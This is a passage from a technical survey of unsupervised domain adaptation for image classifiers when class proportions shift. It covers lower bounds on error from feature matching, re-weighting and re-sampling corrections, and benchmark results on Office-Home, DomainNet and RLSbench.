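Before matching, two classifiers that disagree only about shops disagree on 50 percent of the source and 90 percent of the target, so ½ d is 0.4. Matching moves this 0.4 from the ½ d term to λ. The theorem still holds, but the part of it that a developer can compute drops to zero while the target error rises to 40 percent.

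*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu et al., 2019) proves the same result for any two-class problem and tests it on artificial data with these proportions. Source-only training reached 89.4 percent accuracy on the target, while DANN reached 59.1 percent, close to the 60 percent that perfect matching allows. When the source and target were both balanced, DANN exceeded 99 percent.

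### A lower bound for imperfect matching

Training rarely matches the features exactly. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, cover the general case with a lower bound on the two errors together:

εₛ + εₜ ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)², provided that J_Y ≥ J_Z.

J_Y is the distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and J_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For distributions P and Q with average M,

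J² = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The proof follows the class proportions from one domain to the other by way of the predictions.

1. The classifier computes its predictions from the features. Processing two distributions in the same way cannot move them further apart, so the predicted class proportions in the two domains differ by at most J_Z.
2. Within one domain, a classifier with error ε predicts class proportions that lie within √ε of the true ones.
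3. The distance from the true source proportions to the true target proportions is at most the sum of the three steps between them, so J_Y ≤ √εₛ + J_Z + √εₜ.
4. Moving J_Z to the left and squaring gives the result, because (√εₛ + √εₜ)² is at most 2(εₛ + εₜ).

J_Y depends only on the two domains, so as training reduces J_Z, the smallest possible total error rises. More data doesn't help, because the bound concerns the distributions themselves. Zhao and colleagues also show that giving each domain its own feature extractor doesn't help. They prove the bound for two classes. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of classes and to CDAN.

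The bound can be very loose. For the shops and monasteries, J_Y² is about 0.147, so with perfect matching the errors must sum to at least 0.07, whereas simple counting gave 0.4. The same proof works with the total variation distance V, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It then gives

εₛ + εₜ ≥ V_Y − V_Z,

which recovers the 0.4. This version also shows how much difference the features have to keep. A classifier without errors needs V_Z to be at least 0.4, and at that distance the best domain classifier is right 70 percent of the time on equal numbers of source and target images. A developer who adjusted DANN until the domain classifier was right only half the time, as *XPASS-Vis* does, would rule out a perfect classifier on such a target.

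Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in DANN training on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digit frequencies differ. On four tasks, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then declined slowly, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but it isn't strong evidence that differing class proportions caused it, since feature matching can also fail when the proportions agree.

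### Wrong pairs at equal proportions

Zhao and colleagues give an example on a line. The source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with class 1 in the right half. The target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with class 1 in the left half. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on both domains. Suppose the feature extractor moves the source points one unit to the right and the target points one unit to the left. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their feature distributions match perfectly. But class 1 is still in the right half of the source and the left half of the target, so any prediction at any point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and the two error rates always sum to 1. Since each class makes up half of each domain, the lower bound is 0 here and does not reflect the failure.

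Johansson and colleagues build a similar case from points in a square, which can be illustrated with invented photographs. Half the pictures in each domain show mailboxes and half show hydrants. In the source the mailboxes are blue and the hydrants red, and in the target the colors are reversed. A network that relies only on color and one that relies only on shape both classify the source perfectly. Both also match the feature distributions perfectly, because each domain has equal shares of the two colors and the two objects. Their training loss is therefore the same, but the color network gets every target picture wrong and the shape network gets every one right.

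Each photograph has the same correct label in both domains, so the covariate shift assumption holds for the photographs. It fails for the features, because "red" goes with hydrants in one domain and with mailboxes in the other. This can happen whenever an extractor maps different images to the same point, which matching feature distributions usually requires.

*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls clues like color in this example "label-flipping features" and reproduces the problem in a task of recognizing smiles in photographs of celebrities. The experiment varies how often a slightly open mouth goes with a smile, so that this clue is misleading in the target, and keeps the class proportions equal. The paper's own method stays accurate, but the experiment has several source domains to compare, while ordinary UDA has one.

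Zhang and Harada (2019), in *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, try to penalize wrong pairs directly. Their loss includes an estimate of the joint error, which uses two extra classifiers to approximate the correct labelings of the source and the target. Because the target labels are unknown, they restrict the second classifier, using a hyperparameter to set how well it must classify source images. The method therefore depends on an assumption about how similar the two labelings are.

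### Covering the target instead of matching it

Johansson and colleagues argue that matching distributions is stricter than necessary. If source images occur wherever target images do, labeled examples are available for every kind of target image, and it doesn't matter that some kinds are more common in one domain. They replace the divergence with a measure of how much of the target lies where the source has little or no data. They compare an example where the source covers the target completely with one where it leaves part of the target uncovered. MMD is larger in the covered case, although that is the case where a learner can succeed. Their measure is 0 in the covered case and 0.33 in the uncovered one.

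Their bound on target error includes an unobservable term for the extra target error caused by information the feature extractor discards. The term is zero if the original image can be recovered from its features. But an extractor that discards nothing can't bring separate domains together, so some risk is unavoidable when the source doesn't already cover the target.

To test how much matching hurts accuracy, Johansson and colleagues removed digits one after another from the target while the source kept all ten. With MNIST as both source and target, no adaptation was needed, and DANN became steadily worse as digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped while few digits were missing but eventually did no better than source-only training. When they kept DANN's features and trained a new final classifier on target labels, it was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely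 on the target. So the features still separated the target classes, and most of the lost accuracy came from applying the source's decision boundaries to them.

Wu and colleagues turn the idea of coverage into a training loss. Their relaxed alignment is satisfied when

Pₜ(z) / Pₛ(z) ≤ 1 + β for all features z.

The relaxed loss lets target features be up to 1 + β times as dense as source features and puts no upper limit on source density. In the example, the ratio of target to source density is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for shops and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for monasteries, so the perfect classifier is allowed once β reaches 0.8. One way to implement this is to rank the source images in each batch by how target-like the domain classifier rates them, and keep only the top 1/(1 + β). On the artificial data where DANN scored 59.1 percent, all five versions of the relaxed loss scored at least 99.5 percent with β =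 4.

Wu and colleagues also ran tests on digits, using a balanced source and a target with either all ten digits or only five. The table shows results for the sorting version with β = 4.

| Task | Target digits | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
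| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |

With five digits missing, DANN fell below source-only training in three of four cases, by as much as 31 points. In the fourth, it gained almost 7 points. Relaxed alignment beat source-only training in all four cases, though once by only 1.3 points, well within the variation between runs. From USPS to MNIST with all ten digits present, relaxed alignment was 6 points worse than DANN.

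A suitable β depends on the target's class proportions, which the developer doesn't know. A larger value tolerates more label shift but weakens the guarantee:

εₜ ≤ (1 + β) εₛ + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β) δ₂ + δ₃.

The
share δ₁ measures how much of the target violates the relaxed alignment, and δ₂ measures how much of the source lies outside clearly separated class regions. The main assumption is that every target image, except for a share δ₃, connects to the source through a chain of similar images with the same label. Wu and colleagues give the example of a source with small and medium cats and dogs and a target with medium and large ones. Such chains prevent wrong pairs because a smooth feature extractor cannot separate the similar images that form them. Theories of label propagation rely on a similar idea. Without a chain, the relaxed loss can still pair mailboxes with hydrants. Wu and colleagues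 describe guaranteeing the right alignment as an open problem for all domain-adversarial methods.

### Weighting the source classes

Tachet des Combes and colleagues keep matching but first correct the source's class proportions. They assume generalized label shift, which means that for every class y,

Pₛ(z | y) = Pₜ(z | y).

Ordinary label shift requires the images of each class to have the same distribution in both domains. Here only the features of each class have to agree, so renderings and photographs of cars can differ as long as the network gives them the same features. Each source image then gets the weight w_y = Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y) for its class, and training matches the weighted source to the target. In the example, shop images get a weight of 1.8 and monastery images 0.2. The perfect classifier's features already match after this weighting, so there is no mismatch to correct.

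The true weights depend on target labels, but the method of Lipton and colleagues can estimate them from predictions. Suppose the classifier recognizes 90 percent of source shops and 80 percent of source monasteries, and labels 83 percent of the target images as shops. Half the source images belong to each class, so the weights must satisfy

0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₂ = 0.83 and 0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₂ = 0.17,

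and the solution is 1.8 and 0.2, as it should be.

The estimate assumes that the classifier has the same error rates within each class in both domains. If target shops look unfamiliar and the classifier recognizes only 70 percent of them, it labels 65 percent of the target as shops. The same equations then give weights of about 1.29 and 0.71, which correspond to a target with 64 percent shops instead of the true 90 percent. Good weights and aligned classes therefore each require the other. Tachet des Combes and colleagues start with all weights at 1 and update them after every pass through the data. They prove that the estimates are stable once the matching has converged, but not that the estimates converge to the true weights.

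If generalized label shift holds, the sum of source and target error is at most twice the source error of the worst class. Matching the weighted features guarantees generalized label shift only if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. That condition already rules out matching a source class to a different target class. In the example on the line, all the true weights are 1, so weighting would change nothing.

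To test the method, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30 percent of the source images in the first half of the classes.

| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | Weighted DANN | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS, original | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| MNIST and USPS, reduced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA, original | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, reduced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
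| Office-Home, reduced | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

The reduction hardly affected source-only accuracy on digits and VisDA, but it cut DANN's gain on VisDA from 13.5 points to 3.8. Weighting restored most of the gain. On 100 further digit tasks with different class proportions, weighted DANN beat DANN every time, and its lead tended to grow with the difference in proportions. All these results use the best test accuracy reached during training, which is oracle selection. This probably inflates plain DANN's results most, since its accuracy declined during training on the reduced digits.

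Researchers still build on this approach. *A Generalized Label Shift Perspective for Cross-Domain Gaze Estimation* (2025) extends it from classes to gaze direction. *Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* (2025) notes that the original analysis assumes both domains have the same classes, and develops a different correction for target domains that lack some of them. Garg and colleagues found that weighted methods can also fail.

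### How much harm to expect

None of these results predicts how much matching will reduce accuracy on a given set of photographs. The lower bounds limit how well matching can do, but a real source-only network may do much worse than that limit. If unfamiliar styles made the source-only network misclassify 60 percent of the target images, perfect matching with a 40 percent error would be a 20-point improvement. This is why DANN could still beat the baseline on the reduced datasets.

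Real training also stops short of a perfect match. If the digits were otherwise balanced, the reduction by Tachet des Combes and colleagues made V_Y about 0.27, so a perfect match without source errors would have meant a target error of at least 27 percent, but DANN's error was about 17 percent. Wu and colleagues removed half the digit classes from the target, which raises V_Y to 0.5, and DANN usually did worse than no adaptation. The harm therefore seems to grow with the shift in proportions, but we cannot tell from two sets of experiments on old benchmarks where it begins to outweigh the benefit on other images.

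The upper bound does not give the missing number either. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) estimates the divergence for different families of classifiers and finds that the bound's tightness depends on the family. Restricting the family lowers the divergence but raises the best joint error, which remains unobserved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes newer theory in which the algorithm may reject a target sample instead of returning a classifier. Rejection could protect a developer from some failures, but it would not measure an adapted network's accuracy on photographs from another continent, where the class proportions and the objects' appearance change together.

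## Tests on long-tailed DomainNet and Office-Home

The digit experiments with missing or reduced classes used small images and at most ten classes. In *Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation*, Tan, Peng and Saenko (2019) tested ten existing methods on larger datasets, using versions of Office-Home and DomainNet they built so that class proportions differ strongly between domains. Some methods scored well below source-only training, but DANN gained 5 points on one dataset and 12 on the other.

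### How the long-tailed versions were made

DomainNet is much larger than Office-Home, with 0.6 million images of 345 classes in six domains, according to *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025). A dataset is long-tailed if a few classes have many images and most have few.

Tan and colleagues found many mislabeled images in parts of DomainNet, so they kept only 40 common classes and four domains: photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. They left the class proportions unchanged because these already differed considerably between domains. This version has 32,112 training images and 13,867 test images, and photographs make up half of each set.

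Office-Home's classes are more even in size, so Tan and colleagues removed images to unbalance them. They put the classes in alphabetical order and took their proportions from a Pareto distribution, a standard formula for long-tailed quantities. The first class is the most common in the target and the last is the rarest, and the source reverses this order. The result is called RS-UT, for "reversely-unbalanced source, unbalanced target". The art domain was too small to use, and the other three have 4,315 images in total. Clip art has only 1,017, or about 16 per class, so accuracy on a rare class can depend on a handful of images. Tan and colleagues altered four datasets of digits in the same way.

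### Ten methods against source-only training

Of the ten methods, MMD, DANN, MCD, JAN and BSP match features or use classifier disagreement. BBSE is Lipton and colleagues' correction for pure label shift. PADA, ETN and UAN are for domains that share only some of their classes, and F-DANN is Wu and colleagues' relaxed alignment method. Tan and colleagues also proposed COAL, which aligns the domains class by class and trains on the most confident pseudo-labels within each class.

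The table gives per-class average accuracy. Five of the published averages do not match the task results printed beside them (MMD on Office-Home, and UAN and ETN on both Office-Home and DomainNet), so the table uses averages recomputed from the task results.

| Method | Digits | Office-Home RS-UT | DomainNet, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 74.8 | 51.6 | 62.5 |
| BBSE | 72.1 | 44.3 | 55.3 |
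| PADA | 72.9 | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| MCD | 73.1 | 44.9 | 65.4 |
| MMD | 75.2 | 52.0 | 67.1 |
| F-DANN | 70.5 | 53.9 | 69.5 |
| UAN | 65.1 | 54.7 | 71.3 |
| ETN | 66.8 | 55.4 | 72.2 |
| JAN | 70.9 | 55.7 | 72.5 |
| BSP | 72.4 | 40.2 | 74.1 |
| DANN | 76.0 | 56.8 | 74.5 |
| COAL | 84.3 | 58.9 | 75.9 |

Excluding COAL, eight of the ten methods score below source-only training on digits, four on Office-Home and one on DomainNet. Tan and colleagues report seven for Office-Home, but even their printed averages show only six. They attribute the better results on DomainNet to its milder label shift. They also tuned every method on one DomainNet task, from paintings to clip art, which may also explain the better results.

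These results already include two measures against label shift. First, Tan and colleagues set the weight of the matching loss in MMD, JAN, DANN and F-DANN 5 to 10 times lower than its default. They report that many methods did much worse with their original settings.

The second is a balanced source, in which every training batch has roughly equal numbers of source images from each class. On the long-tailed task from USPS to MNIST, DANN reached 42.8 percent without balancing, far below the 71.4 percent of source-only training. With balancing, DANN reached 77.3 percent and source-only training reached 75.3 percent. The theory of matching helps explain this. If shops make up 10 percent of the source and 90 percent of the target, the class proportions are 0.8 apart in total variation, and balancing the source cuts the distance to 0.4. Balancing needs only source labels, so a developer can always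 do it.

### Methods designed for unequal proportions

Jiang, Lao and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that class proportions can differ between a source batch and a target batch even when the two domains have the same proportions overall. A random batch of 31 images from 31 equally common classes contains only about 20 different classes. If the source batch has threes but no sixes and the target batch has sixes but no threes, a domain classifier can tell the batches apart by digit without learning anything about style.

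The proposed remedy, implicit alignment, chooses a set of classes for each batch and draws the same number of images per class from both domains. It uses pseudo-labels to find the target images. The network is never trained to predict these pseudo-labels, so a wrong one does less damage than in self-training. On Office-Home RS-UT, MDD alone reached 55.4 percent, MDD with a balanced source 58.5, and MDD with implicit alignment 61.7. Balancing the source accounts for about half of the improvement.

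SENTRY, which decides which predictions to trust by a vote among distorted copies of each image, did better still. Prabhu and colleagues tested whether the vote or the class balancing was responsible for the gain. On the RS-UT task from photographs to clip art, SENTRY's accuracy was 56.8 percent, and 56.2 percent without any balancing. When they minimized entropy on every target image instead of only those that passed the vote, accuracy was 44.9 percent, hardly better than the source-only model's 44.2 percent.

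The most accurate method in the table below is CCA-LSC, from Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation*. It combines domain-adversarial training with losses that pull images of the same class together across domains. It also corrects the pseudo-labels for label shift. After three passes through the data, it estimates each class's share of the target, divides this by its share of the source to get a ratio M, and multiplies the class's predicted probability by

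1 / (1.5 + exp(−√M)).

This weight is about 0.61 for a class four times as common in the target as in the source, and 0.47 for one a quarter as common. The correction can therefore change the predicted class when the top two scores are close, such as 0.45 and 0.40, but not when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

| Method | Office-Home RS-UT | DomainNet, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only, Tan and colleagues | 51.6 | 62.5 |
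| Source-only, Prabhu and colleagues | 54.4 | 66.8 |
| MDD with implicit alignment | 61.7 | 77.3 |
| SENTRY | 65.3 | 81.4 |
| CCA-LSC | 67.1 | 82.3 |

Even against the higher baseline, SENTRY and CCA-LSC gain 11 to 15 points on these datasets. CCA-LSC's lead over SENTRY is less certain. Sun and colleagues used a single random seed, and they report that setting the constant to 1.5 gave the highest target accuracy of three values on one of the test tasks.

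The two source-only baselines differ by 2.8 points on Office-Home and 4.3 on DomainNet. Tan and colleagues tested on the center of each image, while Prabhu and colleagues used the whole image. Clip art often fills the frame, so cropping cuts off part of the object. Cropping lowered source-only accuracy by 2 to 5 points when clip art was the target, but by only 0.3 points on average over the twelve DomainNet tasks, so most of the gap there must have another cause.

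With the higher baselines, six of Tan and colleagues' ten methods would score below source-only training on Office-Home, up from four, and three would on DomainNet, up from one. This comparison is a little unfair to the methods, because their own scores come from cropped images. DANN still beats source-only training on both datasets, but its gain on DomainNet drops from 12 points to under 8.

### Increasing the imbalance step by step

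Measuring how much imbalance a method tolerates takes more than one long-tailed split, so Prabhu and colleagues adapted models from SVHN to versions of MNIST with different imbalance factors. The imbalance factor is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Each version had about 14,500 training images, and all used the same test set. InstaPBM is another method that trains on its own target predictions.

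| Method | Factor 1 | Factor 20 | Factor 50 | Factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| MMD | 53.4 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| DANN | 68.0 | 71.5 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| COAL | 78.8 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| InstaPBM | 90.7 | 77.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| SENTRY | 92.9 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

InstaPBM gains almost 23 points over the baseline on the balanced target but falls slightly below it at an imbalance factor of 100, where SENTRY still gains 17.5 points. MMD is about 15 points below the baseline even with a balanced target, so target imbalance cannot be the main reason it fails here.

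DANN did slightly better at an imbalance factor of 20 than with balanced classes. This may be because Prabhu and colleagues gave the MNIST classes the same size order as the SVHN classes, so a moderate imbalance could bring the two domains' class proportions closer. At that factor, DANN did worst on the most common digits and improved slightly on the rare ones, as the theory of matching predicts.

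Jiang and colleagues found a similar switch from gain to loss for DANN. With a balanced SVHN source and an unbalanced MNIST target, DANN gained 10.8 points under mild imbalance and lost 7.2 under extreme imbalance. Adding implicit alignment turned that loss into a gain of 15.9 points. In the harder direction, from MNIST to SVHN, DANN lost at least 6.9 points in all six settings, and implicit alignment mostly brought it back only to the source-only level.

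Sun and colleagues ran the corresponding test on Office-Home, adapting from clip art to product pictures with imbalance factors of 1, 5, 10 and 20. All the methods they compared lost accuracy as the factor rose, and CCA-LSC was the most accurate at every factor. But they kept the largest class the same size and shrank the others, so the more unbalanced versions also had fewer images, which may explain some of the decline.

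### The same domain pairs with and without the long tail

*Prototypical Distillation and Debiased Tuning for Black-box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports results from the same code on both versions of Office-Home for a group of methods, which lets us see how the long tail affects their gains. These methods receive only a source model's predictions on the target images, not the source images, and learn from those predictions much as self-training does. The table shows gains over source-only accuracy in points, first averaged over the six domain pairs that both versions share and then for the pair with the greatest contrast. ProDDing is the paper's own method.

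| Method | Six pairs, ordinary | Six pairs, RS-UT | Product to clip art, ordinary | Product to clip art, RS-UT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT, adapted | 8.9 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| DINE | 10.0 | 1.3 | 10.7 | −9.6 |
| BETA | 10.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 | −3.4 |
| SEAL | 11.5 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| ProDDing | 12.5 | 8.1 | 14.3 | 2.4 |

All five average gains are smaller on RS-UT than on the ordinary version, but none is negative, although DINE and BETA reduce accuracy on at least one pair. The ranking also changes, with SHOT having the smallest gain on the ordinary version and the second largest on RS-UT. DINE loses accuracy from product pictures to clip art, but it gains 2.1 points there when it receives only the source model's predicted class instead of its probabilities. Perhaps those probabilities carry over too much of the source's class proportions. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary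 results are overall accuracies and the RS-UT results are per-class averages.

The published numbers for the matching methods are harder to compare. Jiang and colleagues list results on both versions of Office-Home, but the source-only accuracy they copy for the ordinary version averages 46.8 percent over the six pairs, lower than the 52.8 percent on RS-UT, which has fewer images and a large label shift. The 46.8 percent figure is the older baseline that already looked too low in the re-runs. In the black-box experiments, source-only training reached 61.4 percent on the same ordinary pairs.

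Whether DANN's gain shrinks or grows on RS-UT depends on the baseline used for the ordinary pairs. On those pairs, DANN scores 13.2 points above the old baseline but 1.4 points below the newer one, while on RS-UT it gains 4.1 points. MDD's gain shrinks with either baseline, from 22.8 points over the old one or 8.2 over the newer one to 2.6 on RS-UT. BSP is the clearest case of a gain that turns negative, since it beats both baselines on the ordinary pairs but falls 11.8 points below source-only training on RS-UT.

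Adaptation gains therefore shrink rather than turn negative for most methods on Office-Home and DomainNet, provided that the source is balanced and the matching is weak. BSP, MCD and PADA are exceptions on Office-Home. Losses are more common on digits.

### How far these datasets resemble a real change of place

The imbalance in RS-UT is artificial. Few real targets would have exactly the source's proportions in reverse, and alphabetical order is unrelated to which objects are hard to recognize or easy to confuse. DomainNet's imbalance comes from how people collected the dataset rather than from the test's design, but the numbers of sketches and photographs of an object need not resemble how common it is in two countries.

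The per-class average also favors methods that spread their predictions evenly across classes, because it penalizes them only slightly for ignoring the target's true class proportions. Tan and colleagues leave overall accuracy out of their main results because the common classes would dominate it.

Later papers do not all use these splits. *Rethinking the Backbone in Class Imbalanced Federated Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) also makes unbalanced versions of Office-Home, but it draws the class proportions at random, divides the target data among three clients and tests on balanced data, so its accuracies cannot be compared with those above.

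The largest limitation of these tests is that the images still differ in style, as they did in the original datasets. In adaptation from photographs to clip art, the benefit of closing the large style gap can outweigh the harm from unequal class proportions. Two sets of ordinary photographs may differ much less in style, but that harm would remain.

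## The RLSbench experiments on shifted class proportions

The long-tailed tests used a few fixed class imbalances, and most reported per-class averages. RLSbench, Garg and colleagues' benchmark for relaxed label shift, varies the class proportions over many more domain pairs and measures overall accuracy. It covers 14 datasets, 13 adaptation methods and more than 30,000 trained models. Under the most severe shift in proportions, nearly every method did worse than source-only training, but two simple corrections recovered much of the lost accuracy.

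### From 56 domain pairs to 560

Eleven of the datasets contain images: Office-Home, VisDA, DomainNet, four BREEDS datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), Camelyon (tissue slides from different hospitals) and FMoW (satellite pictures). One contains online comments, and two contain tables of personal or medical records. Together, the datasets supply 56 pairs of source and target domains with little or no difference in class proportions.

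Garg and colleagues left each source as it was and changed the class proportions of the target, which gave 560 pairs. They drew the new proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. Its parameters are the target's original proportions multiplied by a number α, for which they used 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, as well as no shift at all. If a class originally makes up a share p of the target, its new share is p on average, with a standard deviation of

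√( p(1 − p) / (α + 1) ).

For a class with an original share of 20 percent, the standard deviation of the drawn share is 12 percentage points when α is 10 and 33 when α is 0.5. The draws below are invented but typical for five classes of equal size.

| Target | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| α = 10 | 33% | 9% | 24% | 6% | 28% |
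| α = 0.5 | 88% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 1% |

At 10, every class is still present, though the largest is more than five times as common as the smallest. At 0.5, the most severe level, one class dominates and others are missing, which resembles partial domain adaptation, where the target lacks some source classes.

### Methods and selection without target labels

The methods include DANN, CDAN, FixMatch, SENTRY, CORAL and batch-norm adaptation, along with the importance-weighted versions of DANN and CDAN that Tachet des Combes and colleagues designed for unequal proportions. They also include Noisy Student and TENT. Noisy Student trains one network on the source, uses it to label the target data, and trains a second network on those labels with distorted inputs. TENT takes a network trained only on the source and adjusts only its batch-normalization layers to make its target predictions more confident.

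Garg and colleagues reimplemented all the methods with the same design choices. They set each method's specific settings as its original paper suggested and kept the values fixed across datasets. They chose checkpoints by accuracy on held-out source data, which any developer could do.

This rule matters more as the source and target class proportions diverge. The held-out source data keep the source's proportions, so a checkpoint that has started to misclassify the target's most common class may score no worse on them. For FixMatch, the gap in target accuracy between the checkpoint chosen this way and the best checkpoint grew with the severity of the shift. Oracle selection would therefore have hidden part of the failure, and most of it where the failure was worst.

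Garg and colleagues also object to how earlier studies of this problem evaluated methods. Those studies used different datasets, left out simple baselines, sometimes looked at target labels, and often reported per-class averages instead of overall accuracy on the target data. RLSbench reports overall accuracy, so a method has to do well on the classes that are common in the target data to score well.

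### Gains that turn into losses

When class proportions shifted mildly or not at all, adaptation often beat source-only training. At the most severe shift, the average accuracy of every uncorrected method except Noisy Student fell below the source-only baseline. Earlier theory and experiments had predicted this drop for domain-adversarial training. RLSbench shows that it also happens with self-training and with methods that only adjust an already trained network.

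Noisy Student's resistance may come from generating its first labels before the network adapts, so an early drift toward the wrong class proportions cannot affect them. FixMatch labels images while its network is changing, which lets such a drift feed back into the labels. The experiments did not isolate the effect of this difference.

Averaged over all levels of shift, the results for images are less discouraging, and those for other data follow a different pattern. In the table, the image baseline is source-only training with strong augmentation, and "both corrections" means the re-sampling and re-weighting described below.

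| Data | Uncorrected methods below source-only on average | Highest average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CORAL, SENTRY | FixMatch with both corrections |
| Tables | DANN, CDAN and the weighted versions of both | CDAN with both corrections |
| Text | DANN | Source-only with re-weighting |

Most uncorrected methods still help on average for images because these averages include the pairs with little or no shift in class proportions. Developers can expect some benefit from adapting an image classifier if they know that the target's proportions are close to the source's, but not if they expect a severe change, at least without a correction.

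SENTRY's position is surprising given its large gains on long-tailed Office-Home and DomainNet. It beat source-only training without augmentation but not with it. The metric probably matters too, because SENTRY spreads predictions evenly across classes, which lowers overall accuracy when one class makes up most of the target.

Weighting DANN did not help much either. On images, the weighted version had a slightly lower average than plain DANN, while weighted CDAN did slightly better than plain CDAN. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had found a larger benefit from weighting, but they used oracle selection.

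Label shift also limits alignment on network data. *Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) tests methods that classify the nodes of a network, such as users of the streaming site Twitch, and finds that alignment often improves little on a basic graph network when class proportions differ. The failure is milder than in RLSbench, where many methods made performance worse.

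### Re-sampling during training

The first correction changes which examples the network trains on. In each pass through the data, it balances the classes in the source data, as Tan and colleagues did, and then in the target data, using the network's current predictions in place of the missing labels. The paper calls this pseudo-balancing.

Suppose the target data has 900 pictures of shops and 100 of monasteries, and the network recognizes 90 percent of the shops and 80 percent of the monasteries. It labels 830 pictures as shops, and 810 of them are. It labels the other 170 as monasteries, but 90 of those are shops. If the program then draws 500 pictures from each predicted class, about 753 of the 1,000 will show shops and 247 will show monasteries.

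The target is still unbalanced, but much less than before. If the source is balanced, the distance between the source and target class proportions drops from 0.4 to 0.25, and so does the smallest total error possible with perfectly matched features. A better network would balance the sample further. If it recognized 95 percent of each class, about 34 percent of the drawn pictures would show monasteries.

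The danger in this example is that more than half the pictures in the monastery pile are mislabeled shops, and the program draws each of them about three times per pass. This affects DANN little because it does not train on those labels. FixMatch trains on pseudo-labels, so the errors can hurt it more, although its confidence threshold may remove some of the bad ones.

Garg and colleagues found that re-sampling often helped every method they tried it with. Sun and colleagues disagree about re-sampling the target data. Their method balances the source classes, but when they also used pseudo-labels to balance the target classes on Office-Home, per-class accuracy fell by about 1 percent. They think balancing by unreliable labels damages what the network learns about target images. This small drop in a single method is weaker evidence than RLSbench's broader results, but it fits the example above,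 because the damage should be greatest where the pseudo-labels for rare classes are poor.

*Partial Domain Adaptation via Importance Sampling-based Shift Correction* applies a related idea to targets that lack some source classes. Most earlier methods for that problem weight the loss of each source example, while this one changes how often each example is sampled during training.

### Re-weighting the predictions

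Re-sampling leaves a new problem. A network that trained on balanced data will treat every class as equally common, and the real target may be nothing like that. The second correction therefore adjusts the finished classifier's probabilities for the target's proportions:

p′(y) = w_y p(y) / Σ w_j p(j), summed over the classes j, with w_y = Pₜ(y) / Pₛ(y).

For example, the network might give a picture a probability of 0.6 for shop and 0.4 for monastery. If 20 percent of the target pictures show shops and 80 percent show monasteries, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, since training was balanced. Multiplying the probabilities by these weights gives 0.24 and 0.64. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.27 for shop and 0.73 for monastery, so the prediction changes from shop to monastery.

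Re-weighting changes no image features and requires no training, so trying it takes very little computation. It can also improve a source-only network. On the text data in RLSbench, source-only training with re-weighting had the highest average accuracy. On the tabular data, it came second, just behind CDAN with both corrections. For both kinds of data, correcting the class proportions met much of the apparent need for adaptation.

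On images, by contrast, re-weighting the augmented source-only network raised its average, but most adaptation methods still did better. FixMatch did best both with and without the corrections. So adaptation helps on images beyond adjusting for how common each class is.

Adding both corrections to a method often raised its accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when the proportions had not shifted. Corrected versions of DANN and CDAN clearly outperformed the weighted versions designed for this problem, and corrected FixMatch outperformed SENTRY. Batch-norm adaptation also improved considerably, as expected, since its feature averages depend on the class proportions.

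Noisy Student was again the exception, as the corrections slightly lowered its average on images. Re-weighting may have been the cause, since re-sampling generally helped. Garg and colleagues note that the benefit of re-weighting depends on the method and the severity of the shift.

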